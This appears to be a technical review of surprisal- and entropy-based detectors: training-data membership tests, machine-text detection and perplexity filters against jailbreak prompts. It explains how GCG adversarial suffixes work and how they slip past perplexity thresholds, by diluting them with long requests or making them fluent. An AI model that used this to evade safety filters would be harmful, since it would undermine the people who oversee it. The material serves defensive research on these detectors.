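An early method, Min-K% Prob, uses only the most surprising tokens in a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) averages the log-probabilities of the least probable 20% of tokens and treats a low average as a sign that the text is new to the model. The average AUROC was 0.72, 7.4% better than perplexity, the best of the older methods. Min-K% Prob does not adjust for entropy, so its 20% can include names and other unpredictable tokens.

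*Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) adds that adjustment. Its method, SURP, selects tokens whose log-probability is in the lowest k% for the text and whose position has entropy below a threshold. Zhang and Wu describe the model's prediction at such a position as "certain but wrong". "Hill" would qualify, but the neighbour's name would not. The score is the average log-probability of the selected tokens.

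They first tested SURP on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages about events from before and after the models' training. With Meta's LLaMA-7B and passages of 32 words, SURP had an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier method. The gain was about as large with LLaMA-13B, from 0.678 to 0.868. But on four models from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, SURP beat the best earlier method by only 0.003 to 0.023 on passages of 32 or 128 words.

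All these figures are somewhat optimistic because Zhang and Wu searched for the best combination of 20 entropy thresholds and 10 values of k in every experiment. They gave Min-K% Prob its best setting too, but it has only one parameter to adjust. They note that one could choose the settings on a separate validation set instead.

One of their analyses supports the basic idea more directly. They tested OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on passages from the middle of books. Combining the two conditions helped, though the result was still far from reliable. SURP's AUROC was 0.649 at best, compared with as low as 0.52 for the entropy condition alone, around 0.56 for the low-probability condition alone, and 0.589 for Min-K% Prob. On the opening passages of books, a method based on ordinary file compression scored 0.739 and SURP 0.627. Zhang and Wu suspect that the contents lists and formatting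 in those openings suited the compression method.

Min-K%++, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, uses entropy in another way. It keeps all the positions and standardises each token's log-probability. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the formula for each token as

(log p(xₜ) − μₜ) / σₜ

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, each weighted by its probability. The mean log-probability is the negative of the entropy, so this is the standardised excess with its sign reversed. The method then averages the lowest values in the text, as Min-K% Prob does.

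On WikiMIA, Min-K%++ improved on the next-best method by between 6.2% and 10.5% in AUROC, averaged over five models, according to Zhang, Sun and colleagues. Results were much weaker on MIMIR, a benchmark that compares texts from the training and test portions of the Pile, a large public dataset. The project page by Zhang, Sun and colleagues gives these average AUROCs over seven kinds of text for Pythia models of five sizes:

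| Method | 160M | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.535 | 0.544 | 0.549 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.526 | 0.536 | 0.542 | 0.552 | 0.559 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.524 | 0.541 | 0.553 | 0.570 | 0.587 |
| Comparison with a second model | 0.522 | 0.546 | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.587 |

The advantage of standardising grows with the size of the model, but even the best result is only slightly better than guessing.

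Later tests on MIMIR show that standardising can also make detection worse. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K%++ had a higher AUROC than Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia text with the largest model (0.603 against 0.575), but it did worse on GitHub code at every model size. With the smallest model, its AUROC on code was 0.512, against 0.736 for Min-K% Prob. Both methods stayed below 0.56 on general web pages and biomedical papers.

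The new pages in the WikiMIA benchmark describe later events than the old ones, so they contain names and facts that the old pages could not include. A method can therefore do well on WikiMIA by recognising unfamiliar subjects, even if it can't tell whether the model has trained on a particular passage. *Gap-K%* explains that the MIMIR benchmark keeps the differences between its two groups of texts as small as possible.

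Zhang and Wu's own MIMIR figures are much higher, probably in part because of their filtering. They used only the version of the benchmark in which the new texts share at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data, which makes those texts less typical of it. Even so, SURP did only slightly better than plain perplexity. With the 12B Pythia model, it raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.702 on Wikipedia and from 0.621 to 0.624 on posts from the technology forum Hacker News.

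The near-chance results on MIMIR matter less for detecting out-of-distribution inputs than for investigating copyright, because two similar encyclopedia articles are equally in distribution even if only one was in the training data. WikiMIA is closer to the task because its new pages come from a later period. Its results suggest that entropy can help detect this kind of shift, though how much it helps varies greatly between models.

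### Detecting machine-written text

Fast-DetectGPT uses the same comparison to recognise machine-written text. People choose words for many reasons, while language models tend to choose high-probability words. Machine-written text should therefore have lower surprisal than expected from its entropy.

The older method, DetectGPT, altered a passage many times and compared the probability of the original with those of the altered versions. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaces the alterations with alternatives drawn from the model's predictions at each position, keeping the original text before that position as context. One forward pass provides all the predictions it needs. The resulting score, called "conditional probability curvature", can be written in terms of excess surprisal:

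curvature = −Σ excess(tₙ) / √(Σ σₙ²)

Passages with a high score are more likely to be machine-written. The score adds up the excess before dividing by the overall spread, so a single token at a near-certain position can't dominate it as it can dominate an average of standardised values.

Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.9887 when the model that wrote the text also scored it, and 0.9338 when a different model did the scoring. In both cases it closed about three-quarters of the gap between DetectGPT's AUROC and a perfect score, and it was 340 times faster. These results come from a set of known models and datasets. Detectors of machine-written text can work well on one model's output but fail badly on another's or on edited text.

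These results also show that an unusually low excess can be informative. If a service's normal messages come from people, a bot-written message is out of distribution even though every word in it is predictable, and a detector that flags only high values will miss it.

All measures based on entropy need the probability of every possible token, but many commercial services return only the few most probable ones. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities and then applies Fast-DetectGPT as before. In its example, the tokens "Joe", "Biden" and "Donald" have probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 after "President", and how the other 0.28 is divided is unknown. The entropy is about 6.3 bits if 50,000 tokens share it equally, but about 2.3 bits if only three do. "Biden" has a surprisal of 2.1 bits in both cases, but its excess over the entropy is −4.2 bits in the first and −0.3 bits in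 the second, so the result depends heavily on the estimate.

### Using a second model as the baseline

Entropy describes how predictable a position is for one model. Comparing a token's likelihood under two models with different training shows which model predicts the token better. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces this use of likelihood ratios to Ren and colleagues (2019), who compared a model of the normal data with a second model that captured the data's background statistics. Gangal and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language models, training the background model on random combinations of words.

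The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the best possible detector is the ratio of a text's probability among normal inputs to its probability among abnormal ones. In practice nobody knows what the abnormal inputs will look like, so we have to use the second model's probability in place of the true one. Using one model's likelihood alone amounts to assuming that every sequence is equally likely among abnormal inputs.

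Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use a base model as the stand-in and compare it with a fine-tuned version, as in the earlier example of the baggage question. Over a whole text, the logarithm of their ratio is

score = Σ (surprisal under the tuned model − surprisal under the base model)

A higher score means the text is more likely to be out of scope. A name that is hard for both models to predict adds almost nothing to the score. The two models usually share a tokeniser, so a program can also calculate the difference for each token.

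They tested this with several open models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the AUROCs were:

| Normal inputs | Abnormal inputs | One model's likelihood | Ratio of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant (SNIPS) | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
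| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Emails (SpamAssassin) | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The AUROC of 0.008 means likelihood alone ranked the two groups in almost exactly the wrong order. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to length. Every additional token lowers the probability of a whole text, so the long newsgroup posts looked less likely than the short review sentences. Averaging surprisal over the tokens would remove much of this effect, so the first row exaggerates the benefit of a second model.

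The ratio still helped on the assistant requests, where the differences are finer, but on CLINC150 a true positive rate of 95% came with a false positive rate of 38%. A method that also used the category labels of the normal requests reached an AUROC of 0.982 on that dataset.

The ratio did worse than likelihood alone on text-message spam. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues explain that a base model is a good stand-in only if the abnormal inputs are natural language. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to avoid filters, and neither model predicts these spellings well, so subtracting one surprisal from the other removes much of the signal. The gibberish in early adversarial suffixes would probably cause the same problem. The ratio is better suited to fluent requests outside a service's scope, such as the soup recipe sent to an airline. If examples of the abnormal inputs are available, the second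 model can be trained on them, and fine-tuning it on spam raised the AUROC for text messages to 1.000.

Short questions were also difficult. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned for mathematics, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of only 0.21 for separating mathematics problems from general reading questions. The researchers therefore let the tuned model answer first and calculated the ratio for the answer, which raised the AUROC to 0.64. With a model tuned for legal text, the same change raised it from 0.25 to 0.91. Of their four variants, only scoring the answer stayed above 0.5 in all the tests they show for these two models, but it requires the service to generate an answer before deciding whether to reject the question.

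The choice of second model also matters in training-data detection. Zhang and Wu compared each model with a much smaller one from the same family. For the 12B Pythia model, this comparison gave an AUROC of 0.430 on GitHub code, while perplexity from the large model alone gave 0.895. A second model helps only if the difference between the two models reflects the property the detector is meant to find.

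### Separating unpredictable text from gaps in a model's knowledge

Entropy can be high because the text has many plausible continuations (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough to narrow them down (epistemic uncertainty). Excess surprisal does not distinguish between them, although epistemic uncertainty is more relevant to whether an input is unfamiliar.

Given "The village's old stone bridge dates from", a small model might assign equal probability to 64 years, including the correct one. The entropy and the surprisal of the correct year are then both 6 bits, so the excess is 0. A larger model that had learned about the bridge might give the correct year a probability of 0.9, for a surprisal of 0.15 bits. After "My new neighbour's name is", the larger model would do little better than the small one, because general knowledge wouldn't supply the name.

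*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference between models to study the two kinds of uncertainty. The true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text are unknown, so the paper approximates them with a much larger model's predictions. The smaller model's uncertainty probably reflects a lack of knowledge if the larger model is confident, and unpredictable text if the larger model is also uncertain.

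They then tested whether the smaller model's internal values contain this information. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of those values, to predict where the larger model would be more confident. The probes were accurate for individual tokens, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others. A second method, which needed no training examples from the larger model, did better than guessing on the same task.

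A detector could use a probe of this kind to pick out the high-entropy positions worth checking, without running the larger model on every input. The probe would still have the larger model's limits. If neither model has learned about the bridge, both will be uncertain about the year, and it will wrongly appear unpredictable. The larger model can also be confident and wrong.

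## Scoring a whole text by its perplexity

A filter in front of a chatbot has to either let each input through or flag it. The simplest way to decide from surprisal is to compute the perplexity of the whole input and flag the input if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. This takes one forward pass and one comparison. With a threshold of 1,000, the filter flags any input whose surprisal averages more than about 10 bits per token.

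### The first test on attack prompts

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. They scored every prompt with GPT-2. Most of their attacks came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method for finding adversarial suffixes (Zou et al., 2023). They ran the published GCG code against the open model Vicuna-7B for 67 harmful requests and obtained 1,407 prompts, or 21 per request. This is consistent with 20 generated suffixes plus the row of 20 exclamation marks from which the search starts. They didn't count the exclamation-mark prompts as attacks because those prompts didn't work.

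They added 79 human-written jailbreaks for GPT-4 and about 175,000 normal prompts from seven sources. The normal prompts included instructions, passages with questions about them, requests about Python code, and 6,994 messages from people's conversations with GPT-4.

Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and every prompt with a generated suffix was above 200. The prompts ending in exclamation marks stayed below 18, probably because several exclamation marks in a row make another one more likely under the model. The human-written jailbreaks scored about the same as ordinary text. Some normal prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, so no threshold could separate the two groups completely.

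Alon and Kamfonas compared detectors by their F2 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

This equals 5c / (5c + 4m + f), where c is the number of attacks caught, m the number missed and f the number of normal prompts wrongly flagged. A missed attack therefore counts four times as much as a false alarm.

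The best single threshold was 997, which they rounded to 1,000. They also tested a threshold of 400 and a classifier that used the prompt's length in tokens as well as its perplexity:

| Detector | F2 | F2 without human-written attacks | Machine-generated attacks caught (of 359) | Normal prompts wrongly flagged (of about 26,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | nearly all | about 250 |
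| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 335 | about 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | about 1 |

The F2 scores and the count of 355 come from the paper. The other counts are estimates calculated from the two F2 scores in each row, assuming that no human-written jailbreak exceeded either threshold.

If these estimates are right, the threshold of 1,000 had a false positive rate of only about 0.2%. Alon and Kamfonas still call false positives "a significant challenge", and they are when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, about two of every three alarms would be false. The false positive rate could easily be higher in practice, because two-thirds of the normal prompts came from a single dataset of instructions and only 4% were messages that people had typed to a chatbot. Alon and Kamfonas list the lack of more realistic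 data among their study's limitations.

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. According to the paper's text, these were the only misses, but its table also lists four missed machine-generated prompts. A perplexity threshold has almost nothing to detect in readable attacks, and a filter in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) flagged none of 3,000 records of such attacks at any of five thresholds.

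### What the length of a prompt adds

The classifier was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. Unlike a single perplexity threshold, it could learn, for example, to flag a perplexity of 500 in a 45-token prompt but not in a four-token one.

Such a rule works because the normal prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short. An average over a few tokens can be extreme, and the first tokens of any text have little context. For example, a three-token message with surprisals of 14, 10 and 9 bits has an average of 11 bits and a perplexity of 2,048. If the same three tokens appear in a 300-token text whose other tokens average 4 bits, the overall average is 4.07 bits and the perplexity is about 17.

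One-token messages such as "Hi", "yes" and "Continue" had no perplexity in the study, because a text's first token has no surprisal value without a start-of-text token before it. These messages make sense as replies in a conversation, but the test scored them without any preceding conversation.

An attack with a suffix can't be that short, because it contains a complete request and the suffix. The machine-generated prompts were also similar in length, with none much longer than 60 tokens. The classifier could therefore learn the narrow range of lengths where a high perplexity meant an attack. On the data without human-written attacks, this raised F2 from 91.6% to 99.1%.

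That gain depends on the test attacks resembling the training attacks. Alon and Kamfonas trained on half of the attack prompts and divided the rest between validation and testing. Every request appeared with about 20 different suffixes, so unless they kept all of a request's prompts in the same split, most requests in the test set had also appeared in training. All the suffixes came from one method with its default settings. The classifier had no training examples of the same suffix after a page of text, which would produce a different combination of length and perplexity.

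### How ordinary text dilutes an odd passage

When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against prompt length for the machine-generated attacks, with both on logarithmic scales, the points formed a falling line. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* shows that averaging alone can produce this pattern.

Suppose that a request of nᵣ tokens has perplexity PPLᵣ and a suffix of nₛ tokens has perplexity PPLₛ. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so the logarithm of the overall perplexity is an average of the two logarithms, weighted by the number of tokens:

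log PPL = (nᵣ log PPLᵣ + nₛ log PPLₛ) / (nᵣ + nₛ)

Fraser's simulation used requests averaging 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10, and a suffix of 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. The request averages 3.32 bits per token and the suffix 14.61. The average prompt therefore totals 14.5 × 3.32 + 28 × 14.61, or about 457 bits. Dividing by 42.5 tokens gives 10.8 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 1,700.

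If the suffix stays the same and only the request gets longer, the formula gives these values:

| Request length (tokens) | Suffix's share of the tokens | Average surprisal (bits) | Overall perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14.6 | 25,000 |
| 14.5 | 66% | 10.8 | 1,700 |
| 20 | 58% | 9.9 | 960 |
| 50 | 36% | 7.4 | 170 |
| 100 | 22% | 5.8 | 55 |
| 500 | 5% | 3.9 | 15 |

The overall perplexity falls below a threshold of 1,000 when the request reaches about 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence. When the request is 500 tokens long, the perplexity is 15, which is normal for English prose. The suffix is as odd as before, but it now makes up only one token in 19.

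If the threshold were lowered from 1,000 to 100, the filter would still miss the suffix when the request exceeded about 67 tokens, and it would flag many more normal prompts.

The calculation uses the same suffix perplexity, 25,000, for every request, which assumes that the request does not change the probabilities of the suffix's tokens. Fraser calls this "a big assumption". The formula is exact without it if PPLₛ is the suffix's perplexity given the request before it. The assumption would fail if the request already contained the suffix, because a model gives a string much higher probability the second time. It is a reasonable approximation for a suffix of near-random tokens after an unrelated request.

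To test the idea, Fraser drew random values for the two lengths and two perplexities, computed the overall perplexities, and plotted the results over real attack prompts. The simulated points were often hard to tell apart from the real ones. This is a comparison by eye, and the post doesn't explain how Fraser chose the averages and spreads of the random values. It therefore shows that dilution is enough to produce the pattern, but doesn't rule out other causes.

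The reproduction of the original measurements is more exact. For the 79 human-written jailbreaks, Fraser's GPT-2 perplexities differed from the published ones by a relative root-mean-square error of 0.2%. Fraser used only 2,000 samples of normal prompts, but the plot for SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, looked nearly identical to the original. The machine-generated attacks were different prompts, taken from another collection, but they showed the same relationship between length and perplexity up to 60 tokens. Fraser didn't recompute the classifier's F2 scores, so the reproduction confirms only the perplexities.

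Fraser's collection also included attack prompts of up to almost 2,000 tokens. The post treats the longer prompts as a separate population with its own slope, because their perplexity fell more slowly with length. The dilution formula predicts a similar flattening without a second population. With the values above, making the prompt 1% longer lowers its perplexity by about 5% at 42.5 tokens and about 1% at 200.

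Fraser found it increasingly hard to distinguish requests with a suffix from the same requests without one as their length approached 1,000 tokens. At that length, the formula gives a perplexity of about 12 with the suffix and 10 without it. Most of the SQuAD prompts had perplexities between 10 and 90, so ordinary variation between texts is far larger than the effect of the suffix.

### Choosing the threshold

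A threshold of 1,000 suited a particular mixture of prompts, scoring model and way of weighing errors. An operator without example attacks can set the threshold using only normal prompts. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) chose a threshold that would wrongly flag about 1% of safe prompts, which came to 106, about a tenth of the earlier one.

At that threshold, the filter caught 28.7% of 18,790 jailbreak prompts, the lowest share of the three existing filters in the comparison. Llama Guard, Meta's language model for classifying unsafe text, caught 57.5%. The attacks came from ten methods, none of which was GCG, so the low figure is weak evidence of how well the threshold works against gibberish suffixes. Three of the methods encoded the request or translated it into Zulu, and a filter that caught all of those prompts and no others would have scored 30%.

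Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, did include GCG. They scored prompts with Llama 2 7B and set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts, far more than Alon and Kamfonas's results would suggest. One possible reason is that a single unusual request in the set could have raised the threshold above the perplexity of many GCG prompts.

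The filter also let through every prompt from the eight other types of attack, including harmful requests in Bengali. It had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 filters in the ranking and added almost no delay. But it reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 3 8B only from 13% to 10%, since the model already refused most of these requests.

### The heuristics in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding safety checks to chatbots, includes two detectors that use perplexity computed with GPT-2 Large. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends them as a fast and cheap alternative to asking a language model whether each input is safe. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a check takes 115 milliseconds on average on a separate server with a graphics processor, and about two seconds on one without. If the server fails or can't be reached,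 the library logs the error and allows the request, so operators need to monitor the detector too.

One detector divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags the input if

length / perplexity > 89.79

This ratio rises as perplexity falls, so the rule flags long, fluent inputs, even though jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity according to the same documentation. The rule makes more sense for human-written jailbreaks. Most of the 79 in Alon and Kamfonas's set had perplexities between 20 and 60, and some were more than 1,000 tokens long. A GCG prompt is short and has a high perplexity, so its ratio is close to zero.

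The threshold is the average ratio for a set of known jailbreaks. The distributions overlap heavily:

| Length / perplexity | Jailbreaks | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 12.90 | 0.46 |
| Median | 47.32 | 2.40 |
| Mean | 89.79 | 27.11 |
| Upper quartile | 116.94 | 18.78 |
| Maximum | 1,380.55 | 3,418.62 |

At the default threshold, the detector caught 31.19% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of the other prompts. The size of the typical values suggests that length is measured in characters rather than tokens. If so, any text with a perplexity of 30 exceeds the threshold once it is longer than 2,694 characters. A pasted article or a long set of instructions could easily exceed it. NVIDIA inspected the false positives and found some mislabelled jailbreaks and many prompts that resembled system prompts. It considers the rule generally safe for services that answer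 simple questions.

For jailbreaks in readable English, the library now also offers a detector that doesn't use perplexity. It turns the input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and classifies it with a set of decision trees. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) report that this approach missed 4.4% of the jailbreaks in one public collection, with a false positive rate of 0.4%. Most of their training data came from the same researchers' collection, which probably helped. It missed 81% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, a different set of user prompts. They did not compare it with the perplexity detectors.

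NVIDIA's other perplexity detector targets GCG. For inputs of more than 20 words, it computes the perplexity of the beginning and the end separately and flags the input if either exceeds 1,845.65. Scoring the end separately avoids much of the dilution, because a longer request doesn't add more ordinary tokens to the average. In the earlier calculation, a 500-token request followed by a 28-token suffix had a perplexity of 15. Scoring only the suffix would give 25,000, and scoring the last 40 tokens, 12 of them from the request, would give about 2,400.

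The detector caught 49 of 50 GCG prompts and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the non-jailbreak prompts. The detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts, so only one could fall below it. The false positive rate doesn't have this problem, but it was measured on mostly English text, and NVIDIA warns that both perplexity detectors produce significantly more false positives on other languages and on program code. Windowed perplexity applies the same idea to every short stretch of an input instead of only its two ends.

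## Locating the passage where a text changes

Windowed perplexity divides a text into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each and usually takes the highest value as the score. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested it against GCG suffixes by splitting each prompt into consecutive windows of ten tokens and flagging the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeded a threshold. The window with the highest perplexity also shows roughly where the odd passage is.

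Averaging surprisal over nearby tokens prevents ordinary text elsewhere in the input from diluting the score. Each token's surprisal still depends on all the text before it, so one forward pass is enough.

### False alarms with ten-token windows

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, without suffixes. Each of five open chat models scored its own inputs, and the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt on all five. Whole-text perplexity did almost as well, missing 1% on one model, probably because the requests were too short to dilute a 20-token suffix much. The test therefore doesn't show how much windows help on longer inputs.

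To measure false positives, they ran both filters on normal instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for comparing chatbots:

| Scoring model | Flagged by whole-text perplexity | Flagged by windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

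Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop about one in ten normal requests. They suggest using the flag to trigger another defence instead, or to help identify malicious users. The choice of threshold probably explains part of the high rate. AdvBench requests are similar to one another, so even their most surprising window is fairly ordinary English, while AlpacaEval covers a wider range of tasks.

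Taking the highest of many windows also makes false alarms more likely in long inputs. Suppose that one in 1,000 windows of ordinary text exceeds the threshold, independently of the others. A 100-token text with ten windows then has a 1% chance of a false alarm, while a 10,000-token text with 1,000 windows has a 63% chance. An operator who expects long inputs needs a higher threshold, or one that rises with length.

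*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that scores only the part of an input that an outsider could have written, such as an email that an assistant has retrieved. This reduces the number of windows to score. Code, web addresses and mathematics could still cause many false positives, according to the paper, because they naturally have high perplexity.

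### How long a window should be

A short window reacts to single rare words, and a long one brings back the dilution. For example, suppose that ordinary tokens have 4 bits each, one rare name has 16 bits, and an odd passage elsewhere consists of 20 tokens with 12 bits each. These are the highest averages that the name and the passage can produce:

| Window length (tokens) | Window containing the name (bits per token) | Window containing the odd passage (bits per token) |
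|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

With one-token windows, the harmless name scores higher than the odd passage. With ten-token windows, the passage stands out. With 100-token windows, the difference is only 1.5 bits, and ordinary texts can easily differ by that much.

The position of the windows matters too. If windows of 20 tokens don't overlap, the boundary between two of them can cut a 20-token passage in half, and each window then averages only 8 bits. A passage is certain to fill a window only if it is at least 2w − 1 tokens long, where w is the window length. For a ten-token window this is 19 tokens, so the 20-token suffixes in Jain and colleagues' test would always fill at least one.

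A window that slides along the text one token at a time avoids the problem. It adds almost no computation, because the program has already computed the surprisal values and only has to average them again. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sliding window of ten tokens to look for signs of manipulation in a model's answers, with a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate within 5%.

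*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compares five window lengths on a harder set of attacks. For each of six open chat models, it uses 1,012 harmful requests with a machine-generated suffix and 1,012 normal prompts. GCG generated 200 of the suffixes, and four newer methods generated the other 812. Several of the newer methods try to make the suffix read like ordinary English.

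Half of the normal prompts were questions from a multilingual collection, and the other half were instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues selected them so that their perplexities had the same distribution as those of three of the newer kinds of attack. Whole-text perplexity could therefore hardly work, and its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51. Non-overlapping windows did much better:

| Scoring model | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 15 tokens | 20 tokens |
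|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The 20-token window had the lowest AUROC on every model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute this to the ordinary text that a longer window includes, and the lack of overlap between windows probably lowered the score further. No length was consistently best. On three of the six models, the single most surprising token separated the two groups at least as well as any longer window, so averaging over neighbouring tokens doesn't always help.

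### Labelling each token as normal or odd

Odd passages vary in length, so a fixed window can't mark exactly where one begins and ends. *Token-level adversarial prompt detection based on perplexity measures and contextual information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead labels each token as normal or odd. The method first appeared in 2023 and was presented at a workshop of the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

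The method compares two explanations for each token. A normal token comes from the language model's predictions, so the cost of calling it normal is its surprisal. An odd token comes from a source that picks at random among tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters, all with the same probability. The cost of calling a token odd is therefore the same for every token. Two penalties complete the formula, which is equivalent to the one that Hu and colleagues give:

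total cost = Σ [(1 − cᵢ) sᵢ + cᵢ u] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is 0 if token i is normal and 1 if it is odd, sᵢ is its surprisal, and u is the surprisal of any token under the random source. The penalty λ applies each time the label changes from one token to the next, and μ applies to each odd label. The method chooses the labels with the lowest total cost.

The penalty on changes reflects the assumption that the tokens of an adversarial suffix are adjacent. A single surprising token among normal ones is more likely to be a rare word than part of a suffix.

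As an example, take the six tokens "Thank Walter for gravel the nineteen", with invented surprisals of 5, 11, 3, 14, 7 and 13 bits. Let u be 8 bits, λ 4 bits and μ 1 bit, so an odd label costs 9 bits. If there were no penalty for changes, the method would label "Walter", "gravel" and "nineteen" as odd, because only their surprisals are above 9. With the penalty, four of the 64 possible sets of labels compare as follows:

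| Tokens labelled odd | Cost of the tokens (bits) | Cost of the changes (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Walter, gravel, nineteen | 42 | 20 | 62 |
| gravel, the, nineteen | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| all six | 54 | 0 | 54 |

The third set takes the fewest bits of all 64. Labelling "Walter" as odd would save 2 bits but add 8 for the two label changes. Labelling "the" as normal would also save 2 bits and add 8. The method therefore labels an isolated name as normal and a common word inside the odd passage as odd.

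A program can read the tokens in order and keep only two totals, the lowest score so far if the current token is labelled normal and the lowest if it is labelled odd. This avoids trying every set of labels, which would be impossible for a long text.

| Token | Surprisal (bits) | Lowest total if normal | Lowest total if odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Walter | 11 | 16 | 18 |
| for | 3 | 19 | 27 |
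| gravel | 14 | 33 | 32 |
| the | 7 | 40 | 41 |
| nineteen | 13 | 53 | 50 |

For example, suppose the program labels "gravel" as odd. If the token before it, "for", is also odd, the total so far is 27. If "for" is normal, the total is 19, plus 4 for the change, or 23. The program keeps the lower total, 23, and adds 9 for "gravel" to get 32. At the end of the text, it takes the lower final total, 50, and traces back through the choices that led to it to recover the labels. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

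λ and μ determine how much evidence the method needs to label a passage as odd. In the example, labelling the last three tokens as odd saves 7 bits before the penalty for the change, so if λ were above 7 bits, the method would label every token as normal. A longer odd passage could still overcome the higher penalty, because its savings add up while the number of changes stays the same.

The result also depends on which tokens the random source includes. If it includes GPT-2's whole vocabulary, u is 15.6 bits, and with μ at 0 a token counts as evidence for an odd passage only if its surprisal is higher than that. The suffix in Fraser's simulation averaged 14.6 bits, which is below this threshold. Using a smaller set of tokens, which reduces u, or a negative μ lowers the threshold.

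### A probability for each token

The labels are either normal or odd, with nothing to show which of them were close decisions. The second version of the method gives each token a probability of being odd. It keeps all the possible sets of labels and gives each a weight that falls as its total cost rises. With costs in bits, the weight is

weight = 2^(−total cost)

The probability that a token is odd is the total weight of the sets in which it is odd, divided by the total weight of all the sets. In the example, this probability is 6% for "Thank", 11% for "Walter", 10% for "for", 81% for "gravel", 80% for "the" and 90% for "nineteen". "Walter" has a higher surprisal than "the" but is much less likely to be odd, because its neighbours are normal.

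The same weights give the probability that the text contains at least one odd token. The set with no odd labels has 8% of the total weight, so this probability is 92%. A program can compute all these probabilities with one forward and one backward pass over the surprisal values, without running the language model again.

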